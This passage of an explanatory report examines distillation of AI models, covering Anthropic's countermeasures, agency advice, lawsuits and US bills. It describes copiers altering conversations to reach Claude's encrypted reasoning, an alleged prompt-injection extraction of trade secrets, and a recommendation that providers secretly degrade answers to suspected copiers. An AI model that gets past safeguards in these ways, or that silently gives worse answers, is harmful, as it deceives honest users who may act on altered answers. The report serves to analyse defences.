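Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in three months, about 15,000 times the benchmark's largest budget. Some defences should work better at that scale. A copier who sends millions of requests gives a detector far larger batches to compare. A watermark too faint to detect after training on 1,000 answers might become detectable if a company trained on millions. The provider can also collect more of the suspect model's text. If training raised the share of selected tokens from 25% to only 25.1%, about 4.7 million tokens would give a $z$ of 5. With that much text, though, any other small oddity in the suspect model's writing would also look significant, so the provider would have to check the result against models it knows were not trained on its outputs.

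Altered answers may be less effective against large-scale copying, since a copier with millions of answers can discard the poor ones. American security agencies say that Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what copiers want. The originals were ordinary chat models about ten times the size of the students, their answers were at most 1,536 tokens long, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice. The campaigns against Claude targeted long reasoning, tool use and programming, where the gap between the original and the student is larger and the answers contain more to learn from. The detectors in the benchmark also lacked the payment details, network addresses and account histories that Anthropic says it used to identify copiers.

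### What Anthropic has done

In February 2026, Anthropic said it was using classifiers (programs that separate suspicious requests from ordinary ones) and looking for coordination between accounts. It was also sharing technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It had tightened checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers had used most often to open fraudulent accounts. Honest students, researchers and founders now have to do more to prove who they are.

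The reported campaigns grew much larger after that. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced a second round of measures and said early evidence suggested a 90% to 99% drop in the data copiers were getting. 许's Chinese news report, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, gives the fullest account of the measures.

Most of them protect Claude's hidden reasoning, probably because a student model learns more from it than from a summary. In Anthropic's own experiments, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarised reasoning. Anthropic doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much it still learned from the summaries.

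Copiers had sometimes gained access to Claude's encrypted reasoning, which customers send back with their next message, by altering the conversation around it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning. If they aren't, it returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, it covers only accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic found most of the abuse among new accounts.

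This check inconveniences some honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages to save space, or add and remove tools during a long job, and developers may have to rewrite these programs. If they let the API drop the reasoning instead, they may pay for many more output tokens, because Claude has to continue without its earlier reasoning.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. According to 许, accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

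Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. This is encouraging, but Anthropic made the measurement itself and can count only the copying it detects. The figure also covers only reasoning tokens. Copiers may still collect ordinary answers, from which they can reconstruct some of the reasoning. Even a 90% cut would still leave a campaign the size of Alibaba's with 15 million exchanges.

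The delay of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is weak evidence that providers can hinder copying, although the loss of chips may also explain it. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, had argued in April that distilled models may not keep their abilities as detection improves, Axios reported.

Copiers are paying customers, so stopping them costs money. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing requests that came to trillions of tokens. Anthropic also warned that copiers can move to a less protected model, so its own defences do little to stop distillation in general if its competitors have none.

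### False alarms and secret changes

Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. How much this matters depends on how common copying is. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of extraction attempts and blocks exactly 1 in 1,000 honest requests. If 1% of a million requests are extraction attempts, it blocks 9,000 of them and about 1,000 honest requests. If only 0.01% are, it blocks 90 attempts and still about 1,000 honest requests, so more than nine in ten blocked requests are honest, and the customers who sent them still pay for them.

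In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful to them. Customers are less likely to notice this than an error message, which they can complain about or try to avoid by rephrasing the request. The agencies also told providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person would need.

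Secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers has an advantage, since a copier who doesn't know that an answer is poor may train on it. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of copying wouldn't know either, so a doctor or engineer could act on an answer that the provider had deliberately made worse.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user, according to the launch announcement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. Anthropic did not notify users when it applied a separate set of safeguards, aimed at people using Claude to develop advanced language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

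WinBuzzer (2026) reported that researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations of the model, and that Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. WinBuzzer describes the hidden safeguards as measures against distillation, but the passage Willison quotes says the distillation measures were visible. The researchers' objection would apply equally to secretly altered answers of the kind the agencies recommend. However, copiers can more easily test what triggers visible safeguards.

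The agencies also want companies to share information with each other, because a copier who spreads requests over several providers may look harmless to each one. Competitors that share information about customers may worry about antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would reduce the antitrust risk for legitimate work on AI security. In his April memo from the White House, Kratsios said the government would share what it knows about foreign distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

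### Terms of use and trade secrets

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. A provider can close the account of a customer who breaks such terms and sue for breach of contract. To sue, it has to find out who the customer is, which is difficult if the customer used a false name and a reseller. If it wins, it may have to enforce the judgment in another country.

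Trade secret law could offer more protection. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot, relied on it in a lawsuit filed in Massachusetts on February 26, 2025. The chatbot allows the public two questions a week and gives medical professionals unlimited use if they verify their licence number and accept the terms. OpenEvidence accused Pathway Medical, a Canadian firm, of using prompt injection (tricking a model with carefully worded instructions) to extract trade secrets and develop a competing system. It also claimed breach of contract, unauthorised access to a computer system, and circumvention of controls that protect copyrighted content.

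Camilla Hrdy, writing for Rutgers soon after the filing, thought the trade secret claim would at first look very strong to the court. But she left open whether courts would treat what Pathway allegedly did as lawful reverse engineering. The terms of use could decide that question, since some courts have held that knowingly breaking such terms to get information counts as improper means. The Supreme Court, however, has indicated that a breach of contract alone doesn't necessarily violate the computer fraud law.

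A victory for OpenEvidence would not necessarily help a company whose competitor had trained on ordinary answers. Prompt injection is used to extract information that the provider meant to keep hidden. Distillation can use answers that would be hard to call secret, because the provider sells them to anyone who accepts its terms.

American law is even weaker against copiers abroad. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese analysis, points out that prosecutors can't easily reach people overseas under the computer fraud law. In a trade secret case, the provider would have to link particular answers from its model to particular abilities of the rival model. Judging by the benchmark, watermarks and lineage tests aren't reliable enough to supply that evidence in court.

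### Bills and sanctions

The US government has said much more about distillation than it has done about it. According to Huxiu, a White House memorandum on national security technology classified foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat. But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, and the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on it. Companies on that list can't buy American technology without a special licence.

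The main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would use export controls and sanctions to punish foreign companies that copy American models. Huxiu reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed it. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the federal government to pass the act and to put the accused Chinese companies on the Entity List.

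Members of both parties proposed a milder bill in October, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency, would write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The guidance could help smaller providers that lack Anthropic's resources, but it would not punish anyone.

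Sanctions might deter companies that need American chips or want to sell abroad, but they would be less of a threat to companies that already face chip restrictions. The government would still have to decide whose evidence to trust, and lawmakers would have to define distillation narrowly enough to leave ordinary research and authorised use alone. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.
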